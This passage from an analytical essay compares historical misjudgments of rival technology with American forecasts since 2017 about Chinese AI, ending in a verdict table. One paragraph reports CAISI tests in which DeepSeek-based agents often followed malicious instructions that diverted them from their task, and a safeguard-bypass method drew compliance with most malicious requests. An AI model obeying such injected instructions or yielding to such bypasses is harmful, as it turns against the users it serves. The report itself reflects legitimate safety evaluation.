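The United States responded on a large scale. Computer and chip companies founded a joint research company in Texas under Bobby Ray Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency. In 1984 Congress relaxed antitrust law for such ventures. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over a decade on projects such as a self-driving military vehicle and an electronic assistant for fighter pilots.

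MITI's project ended in 1992, after the government had spent more than $400 million. The project built working machines that ran many processors at once, but hardly anyone wanted to buy them because ordinary computers had improved so quickly. MITI offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners. Computers can now do much of what the project promised, but Japanese companies did not lead that development, so the warning was overstated rather than early.

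The project published its plans and results, so secrecy cannot explain this error. American observers saw that MITI could bring eight companies together and inferred that it could make them succeed. But the companies were reluctant to put in their own money and kept most of their engineers on products they could sell. Memory chips were also a misleading precedent, because everyone knew what a better chip would look like, whereas the Fifth Generation was a bet on one approach to AI, and the bet failed. Americans corrected their view mostly because of the lack of products, after the American money had been committed.

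### Belfield's argument

Belfield uses the German bomb and the missile gap to argue that a country should first make sure it is in a race. In both cases, able and well-meaning people helped speed up a dangerous technology because they believed a totalitarian enemy was doing the same. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation during the missile gap, was so sure war was coming that he did not join its generous pension plan. He later wrote that he and his colleagues had been working obsessively on "a wrong problem".

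Belfield fears that AI researchers could make the same mistake about China. He thinks no one should advocate a sprint without high confidence that a rival is already sprinting. For evidence of that, he suggests looking for top researchers who stop publishing, large concentrations of compute and unusual government spending. He also warns that secrecy can protect a false belief, and urges scientists not to give up their influence too easily, since neither sprint could have happened without them. He and a co-author made a similar case in *Why policymakers should beware claims of new “arms races”* (2022). It borrows the political scientist Charles Glaser's term "suboptimal arming" for a build-up that does not suit a country's actual situation.

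The advice is sound, because finding out what a rival is doing usually costs much less than racing it. The American atomic project cost about 0.4% of national income in its peak year, while Bush had not begun to look for its German counterpart. Some of Belfield's history is less reliable. He thinks fear of a missile gap may have brought intercontinental missiles forward by about five years. But Dwight Eisenhower had already given the American missile top priority in 1955, two years before the scare, so the scare probably affected how many missiles America built more than when it got them. Belfield also follows Ellsberg in saying that the June 1961 estimate found only four Soviet missiles, but that estimate still allowed for 50 to 100.

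Good information does not always stop a race. Belfield acknowledges that the United States kept building missiles after learning in 1961 that the Soviet Union was not ahead. Checking also takes time, and the delay would have been dangerous if Germany had been ahead. One reader objected that Belfield was judging the atomic scientists with hindsight, and that the possibility of a Nazi bomb justified their choice. Belfield agrees that the decision was defensible when they made it. His case is stronger for the years after 1942, when better intelligence could have changed the decision to continue.

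### Chosen cases and countable weapons

Another reader pointed out that Belfield's two main cases both support his conclusion, while he mentions the Soviet bomb of 1949 only in passing. Belfield replied that he meant the two cases as a cautionary tale, not as a measure of how often countries overestimate their rivals. The six cases here have a similar bias, so they can show how estimates fail but not how often. People remember the bomber gap because it was wrong, and few write books about estimates that were roughly correct. Even the good forecast of September 1961 is famous only because it replaced a bad one.

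The earlier estimates also mostly concerned things that someone could eventually count. Satellites could photograph the launch site, roads and fuel supply that a 1960s missile needed, but photographs can't show what an AI model can do or how skilled a team of programmers is. Another of Belfield's readers suggested that claims of superiority in software may be harder to check for this reason, which would leave more room for misperception.

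AI is easier to judge in one respect, because anyone can test a model that a rival company has released, whereas no American analyst in 1960 had seen a Soviet intercontinental missile up close. Large data centres are also visible from space. It is harder to judge unreleased models and, above all, to predict which line of research will work. Japan's project was the only one of the six mainly about computing, and Americans misjudged it even though they could read its published research.

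## Were American warnings about Chinese AI early or overstated?

Since 2017, prominent Americans have repeatedly warned that China was about to overtake the United States in AI or had already done so. Judged by the same standards as the Cold War estimates, most of the warnings about the most capable models were overstated. The best-known reassurances, by contrast, underestimated China.

### A forecast that was partly Beijing's

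In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company and of a Pentagon advisory board, told a conference in Washington that China would catch up in AI by 2020, be better than America by 2025 and dominate the industry by 2030. The transcript, CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), shows that he was summarising the plan China's State Council had published that summer, though people often quote the timeline as his own prediction. He also made the plan sound bolder than it was. It aimed to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020 and to lead in some technologies by 2025.

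When an audience member asked about the next five years, Schmidt said he assumed that America's lead would last that long but that China would catch up very quickly, so that by the end the two would "kind of be at the same level, possibly". The forecast was overstated for its date, because when the five years ended in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, no Chinese company had anything as good. Chinese models came within a few months of American ones in 2025, so the forecast could be called early if a gap of that size counts as "kind of" level.

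Some of Schmidt's later estimates were better. In testimony to a House committee, Schmidt (2020) called the United States the leader and endorsed an outside projection that China would overtake it in five to ten years, a period that ends in 2030. In February 2021 Schmidt told the Senate that America was "one or two years ahead of China, not five or 10", the South China Morning Post reported. The Senate estimate was right. In Asterisk's *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, Jeffrey Ding says he tracked how long Chinese laboratories took to match GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and found that it was about one and a half to two years.

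### Counting papers

The most precise forecast was about research. In *China May Overtake US in AI Research*, a 2019 analysis for the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, Cady and Etzioni examined more than two million papers published up to 2018. They ranked each year's papers by citations, identified their countries of origin, and extended the trend of the previous five years in a straight line. They therefore expected China to pass the United States in the most-cited half of papers in 2019, in the top 10% in 2020 and in the top 1% by 2025.

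The top-10% forecast required only a small shift, since in 2018 the American share was 29% and the Chinese share 26.5%. China did take the lead, with about 70% more of these papers than the United States in 2021, according to a count by Nikkei and the publisher Elsevier. The top-1% forecast is harder to check because later counts use different cut-offs. Stanford's list of the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2023 had 50 from the United States and 34 from China, but the top 1% would be a couple of thousand papers.

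Cady and Etzioni used a crude method that treated any institution with a web address ending in .com as American, so Alibaba's researchers counted for the United States. They also did not check whether researchers tend to cite their compatriots, a habit that would inflate the score of any country that publishes a lot. But they chose a measure that was countable and changed slowly, and they said in advance how they would count it.

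### The alarm of 2020 and 2021

In the Belfer Center's *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?*, published in August 2020, Schmidt and Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, called China "a full-spectrum peer competitor of the United States" in commercial and security uses of AI. They thought it was on course to overtake America in applying AI within the decade. They used Cady and Etzioni's projection as part of this much larger claim, but Cady and Etzioni had not said that the country with the most-cited papers would build the best AI.

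Much of Allison and Schmidt's evidence was sound. China led in mobile payments, facial recognition and commercial drones, and it was producing 185,000 computer science graduates a year against 65,000 in the United States. But they did not mention large language models, although OpenAI had published GPT-3 that May. GPT-3's abilities came largely from the amount of computation used to train it, whereas they thought that in AI "brain power matters more than computing power".

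They also relied on an investment trend that later reversed. In 2018 Chinese start-ups received half of the venture capital invested in AI, and American ones received 40%. By 2025 private investors were putting about 23 times as much into American AI as into Chinese AI, so "full-spectrum" was an overstatement. But Allison and Schmidt did expect America to keep its lead in advanced chips for the next decade. They also thought America would have the advantage if progress came from breakthroughs rather than from applying known methods, which is roughly what happened.

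Not everyone shared the alarm. In *China Won't Win the Race for AI Dominance*, the economist Frey (2020) recalled how Japanese computers had frightened American experts in 1988. Ding had already told Fortune that China's prowess was exaggerated (Vanian, 2019, *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence*). A later article in the China Leadership Monitor argued that Allison and Schmidt made China look like a stronger challenger than it was by concentrating on research and development.

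In March 2021 the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI), which Schmidt chaired, sent Congress its *Final Report*. It says China has the "might, talent, and ambition" to become the world's leader in AI within a decade "if current trends do not change". In an accompanying letter, the commission's chair and vice chair said China was already a peer in many areas of AI and the leader in some applications. Schmidt was a little more cautious at the public meeting described in Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021), where he said his concern was "that we are ahead but that they are catching up".

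The bluntest warning came that October from Nicolas Chaillan, who had just resigned as the Air Force's first chief software officer. According to Faulconbridge (2021), Chaillan told the Financial Times that America had no chance of competing with China in 15 to 20 years and that it was "already a done deal". He blamed slow innovation, long debates about ethics and Google's reluctance to work with the Pentagon. Chinese companies, by contrast, had to work with their government, he said.

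Chaillan partly retracted his claim within days. The War Zone's *Ex-Air Force Tech Boss Eviscerates Pentagon For Already Losing The AI Race* describes his argument with Raj Iyer, the Army's chief information officer, who called it "absolutely not true" that China led in military AI. Chaillan answered that he "never said we lost the AI war", only that America would lose if it didn't wake up. He was also frustrated with his job and complained of spending his time on "basic cloud things and laptops". He may still have been right about Pentagon software, but he learned little about China from working there.

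### Reassurance that went too far

The mood changed after ChatGPT's release. In June 2023, Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding published "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess" in Foreign Affairs in response to American executives who warned that regulation would let China get ahead. Chinese researchers had told the three that China's language models were at least two or three years behind. The three concluded that the gap was "years, not months".

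Toner and her co-authors were right about many details. Baidu showed only prerecorded examples when it launched Ernie Bot, its answer to ChatGPT. An earlier Chinese system, WuDao 2.0, had impressed Western journalists in 2021 with ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as GPT-3. But WuDao combined several models, which inflated the count, and more parameters do not by themselves make a model better. Toner and her co-authors also found 17 Chinese language models trained on Nvidia's chips and only three trained on Chinese chips.

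But Toner, Xiao and Ding understated Chinese progress. In May 2024, less than a year after their essay, a Chinese model passed GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index, and China's lag on that index has not exceeded 14 months since 2023. The Soviet atomic bomb of 1949, which came years before the CIA expected it, was a closer parallel than the bomber and missile gaps, to which they had compared the fear of China.

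Schmidt made the same mistake later, with less excuse. In May 2024, the month of the Chinese advance, he said the United States was probably two or three years ahead, which he called "an eternity" in his world, Fortune (2024) reported. In November he told a Harvard audience that America was falling behind, according to The Harvard Crimson (2024). He was more measured in a Bloomberg interview transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*, where he said he had thought China was two to two and a half years behind but had been wrong, because new models such as Alibaba's Qwen had caught up or come very close.

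Schmidt underestimated China in May and overestimated it in November. It was fair to call the race "very close," but not to say the United States was "falling behind." On Epoch's index, the gap between American and Chinese models never fell below four months through the end of 2025.

### DeepSeek, January 2025

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. OpenAI had previewed o1, its first model of this kind, in September 2024 and released the full version in December. DeepSeek reported that R1 did about as well as o1, which would put DeepSeek about six weeks behind OpenAI's full release, or four months behind the preview. DeepSeek made the weights free to download and said R1 cost users 20 to 50 times less than o1.

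The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" on 26 January, in a post that Fortune (2025) reproduced. The phrase was already familiar. Schmidt had told his audience in 2017 that "this is that moment", and he and Allison later used the phrase for China's shock when a Google program beat a world champion at the board game Go. The phrase fit the American reaction better than it fit R1. It was a poor description of the technology because the Soviet Union had reached orbit first, whereas DeepSeek had followed OpenAI.

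By Monday 27 January DeepSeek's free app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's App Store, and investors were selling. Nvidia lost $592.7 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company, according to Carew, Cooper and Banerjee in *DeepSeek sparks global AI selloff, Nvidia losses about $593 billion of value*. Shares in the power producer Vistra fell 28%, and shares in Vertiv, which makes data-centre equipment, fell 30%. Investors feared that if a small company could train a strong model so cheaply, the world would need fewer chips, data centres and power stations.

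Adrian Cox, an analyst at Deutsche Bank, wrote the same day that cheaper AI would probably mean more AI. MoneyWeek's *China's DeepSeek AI is a 'Sputnik moment' for the US* reported that Nvidia's shares rose almost 9% on Tuesday. That recovered a little over two-fifths of the loss. Cox was right, and the big American technology companies greatly increased their spending on computing.

#### The six-million-dollar model

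The $5.576 million figure that frightened investors came from DeepSeek's paper about V3, the model on which it had built R1. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek calculated the cost of 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It trained the model on Nvidia H800s, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 export controls. DeepSeek stated plainly that the figure left out its earlier research and its trial runs with different designs and data.

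Outsiders can check whether the number of hours is plausible. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token in the training data. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The total is about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gives 2.9 × 10²⁴ on slightly different assumptions and converts this into about 2.5 million hours, close to what DeepSeek reported.

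DeepSeek's figure was credible for what it covered, but comparing it with the entire budgets of American companies was a mistake. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers alone had cost about $1.6 billion. A fairer comparison came from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had an interest in the matter as a competitor. He said Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released six months before V3, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. That made V3 several times cheaper, at a time when training costs were falling quickly for everyone.

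#### What later tests found

In September 2025 CAISI published tests comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions designed to divert them from their task. When testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, that DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

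These results do not mean that Americans had overrated R1 in January, because one of the models it was compared with, GPT-5, was almost seven months newer. DeepSeek's V3.1, which came out in the same month as GPT-5, makes a better comparison, and it scored lower on almost every benchmark. DeepSeek had been very close to the frontier in January but had fallen further behind by August. The effect on users lasted longer. CAISI found that downloads of DeepSeek's models from public libraries had risen by nearly 1,000% since January.

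After R1, most American estimates of China's lag fell to months. In March 2025 CSIS, a Washington think tank, considered it unrealistic to expect an American lead of more than a year or two (Lim 2025, *Chinese advances like DeepSeek have 'narrowed' AI gap with U.S.*). The investor Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google in China, estimated that Chinese companies were about three months behind in some core technologies. In June Trump's adviser David Sacks said the lag was perhaps three to six months.

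### The record

Unless otherwise noted in the table, the verdicts are about the most capable models, since most of the speakers seem to have meant those. "Open" means the forecast's date has not yet passed.

| Who | When | Claim | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt, summarising Beijing's plan | November 2017 | China level by 2020, ahead by 2025, dominant by 2030 | American models led in 2020 and 2025 | Overstated for the first two dates; 2030 open |
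| Schmidt's own forecast | November 2017 | Roughly level in five years, "possibly" | China was well over a year behind in 2022 and months behind by 2025 | Early on a loose reading, otherwise overstated |
| Cady and Etzioni | 2019 | China leads in the top 10% of AI papers in 2020 and the top 1% by 2025 | China was far ahead in the top 10% by 2021 | Right for the top 10%; top 1% unsettled |
| Ding | July 2019 | China's AI prowess is exaggerated | Chinese laboratories took up to two years to match GPT-3 | Right |
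| Schmidt | January 2020 | China overtakes in five to ten years | Not by 2025 | Open until 2030 |
| Frey | June 2020 | China won't win | It has not so far | Right so far, but without a date |
| Allison and Schmidt | August 2020 | China is already a peer across the board and will overtake in applying AI within the decade | China led in several applications but trailed in language models and chips | Overstated about 2020; forecast open |
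| Schmidt | February 2021 | America is one or two years ahead | The lag for GPT-3 was one and a half to two years | Right |
| NSCAI | March 2021 | China could lead within a decade if trends do not change | Trends changed | Untested |
| Chaillan | October 2021 | The contest is already over | America led the next wave of AI | Overstated |
| Toner, Xiao and Ding | June 2023 | China is years behind, not months | A Chinese model passed GPT-4 after 14 months | Understated |
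| Schmidt | May 2024 | America is two or three years ahead | The gap was 14 months at its widest | Understated |
| Schmidt | November 2024 | America is falling behind | American models stayed ahead | Overstated |
| CSIS | March 2025 | America can't expect a lead of more than a year or two | The lead has stayed under a year | Right so far |
| Sacks | June 2025 | China is three to six months behind | Epoch's average is seven months; other tests range from weeks to eight months | About right, perhaps slightly overstated |
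| Axios | July 2026 | America's lead is gone | Kimi K3 trailed on most broad tests | Overstated |

Schmidt made or helped to make half of these claims, and Allison and Schmidt borrowed from the Allen Institute, so the table contains far fewer independent judgments than rows. It also over-represents people who said something striking. An analyst who privately told a client in 2021 that China was 18 months behind would not appear in it.

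### Papers, releases and state champions

The forecast about papers did better than most of those about models, but one successful short-range forecast is weak evidence that research output is easier to predict. Having a clear measure probably helped the forecast more than its subject did. Schmidt's 2021 estimate and Sacks's 2025 estimate also gave a number of years or months, and both held up fairly well, but Schmidt's 2024 estimate did not, even though it gave a number too. The success of the forecast about papers may even have misled people, because it was natural to assume that the country with the best-cited research would soon have the best products. Published research can spread freely, while a large model also needs chips that China couldn't easily get.

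Since ChatGPT, alarm and reassurance about Chinese AI have followed model releases quite closely, with reassurance after ChatGPT and alarm after Qwen and R1. In November 2025, days after Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, Nolan (2025) reported in *Is China about to win the AI race?* that people in the industry were asking whether China was pulling ahead. Kimi K3 set off another round of such questions the following summer. This pattern arises partly because reporters ask about China's lag when a Chinese model is released, which is when the lag is shortest.

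American releases did not reliably calm people in earlier years. Allison and Schmidt, NSCAI and Chaillan all warned about Chinese AI in the 17 months after GPT-3's release in 2020.

Claims about state direction were a poor guide to which companies would lead. Allison and Schmidt named five national champions that Xi Jinping had supposedly picked: Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, iFlytek and SenseTime. Of these, only Alibaba is now among the makers of China's strongest models. The list missed DeepSeek, which made R1, and Moonshot, neither of which existed until 2023. It is an imperfect test of the claims, because Beijing had given the champions particular jobs, such as self-driving cars for Baidu, and Washington put iFlytek and SenseTime on a trade blacklist in 2019.

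Chaillan's version of the warning has held up no better. He expected China to win the AI race because its companies had to serve the state while Google would not work with the Pentagon. Google now has a Pentagon contract for AI, and there is still little public evidence that DeepSeek or Moonshot builds anything for the PLA.

### When a warning changes the outcome

NSCAI's warning that China might take the lead in AI may look wrong only because the government acted on it. The commission also recommended export controls on chip-making equipment and a strategy of staying at least two generations ahead of China in chips. It finished its work in March 2021, and one of its members, Jason Matheny, joined the White House staff that month. In October 2022, Washington restricted exports to China of both advanced chips and the equipment to make them. If China would otherwise have taken the lead, the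 warning was sound.

This defence doesn't apply to every failed warning. Schmidt's dates of 2020 and 2022 had passed, or nearly passed, before the controls began, and Chaillan was describing 2021. Washington had already cut off Huawei and some surveillance companies, but most Chinese developers could still buy Nvidia's best chips until the autumn of 2022. They were well over a year behind in language models by then, so the controls did not create the American lead.

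Whether forecasts about the years since were early or overstated depends on how much the controls slowed China down, and the evidence is mixed. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. But the gap narrowed after the controls took effect, from 14 months in May 2024 to about eight at the end of 2025. That does not prove the controls failed, because Chinese companies could still get advanced chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023, and other companies smuggled or rented the chips they needed.

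In November 2024, Schmidt said that limiting hardware "worked for a while" but that Chinese companies had since built their own powerful chips, according to The Harvard Crimson. He dismissed the controls too soon. Huawei still produces only a small fraction of the total computing power that Nvidia does, and DeepSeek later failed to train a model on Huawei's chips.

Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. If export controls on chips caused that delay, then without them China might have drawn level by now, and a forecast of parity in the mid-2020s would have been correct. This is a rough calculation, but a serious shortage of chips could plausibly cause a seven-month delay. Overtaking America would have been harder, because a company that catches up by studying its rivals' work has less to learn from them once it reaches the front. The controls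 are therefore a better excuse for mistaken forecasts of parity than for mistaken forecasts of Chinese dominance.

Reassurances are also hard to test. Toner, Xiao and Ding argued that Congress could regulate AI without handing the lead to China, but Congress passed no such law, so nobody knows whether they were right. Warnings can also help create the rival they describe. The controls gave Beijing a stronger reason to support Huawei's chips. If those chips become competitive in the 2030s, the people who called for controls may appear to have predicted a success that the controls helped cause.

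Forecasters could avoid much of this trouble by giving two dates, one with their recommended policy and one without it, but nobody in the table did. They have a chance to do better with the new restriction on renting American chips abroad, because some commentators have already predicted that the lag will reach nine months. If it does, and Chinese developers haven't fallen behind for some other reason, NSCAI's warning will look more reasonable than it does now.
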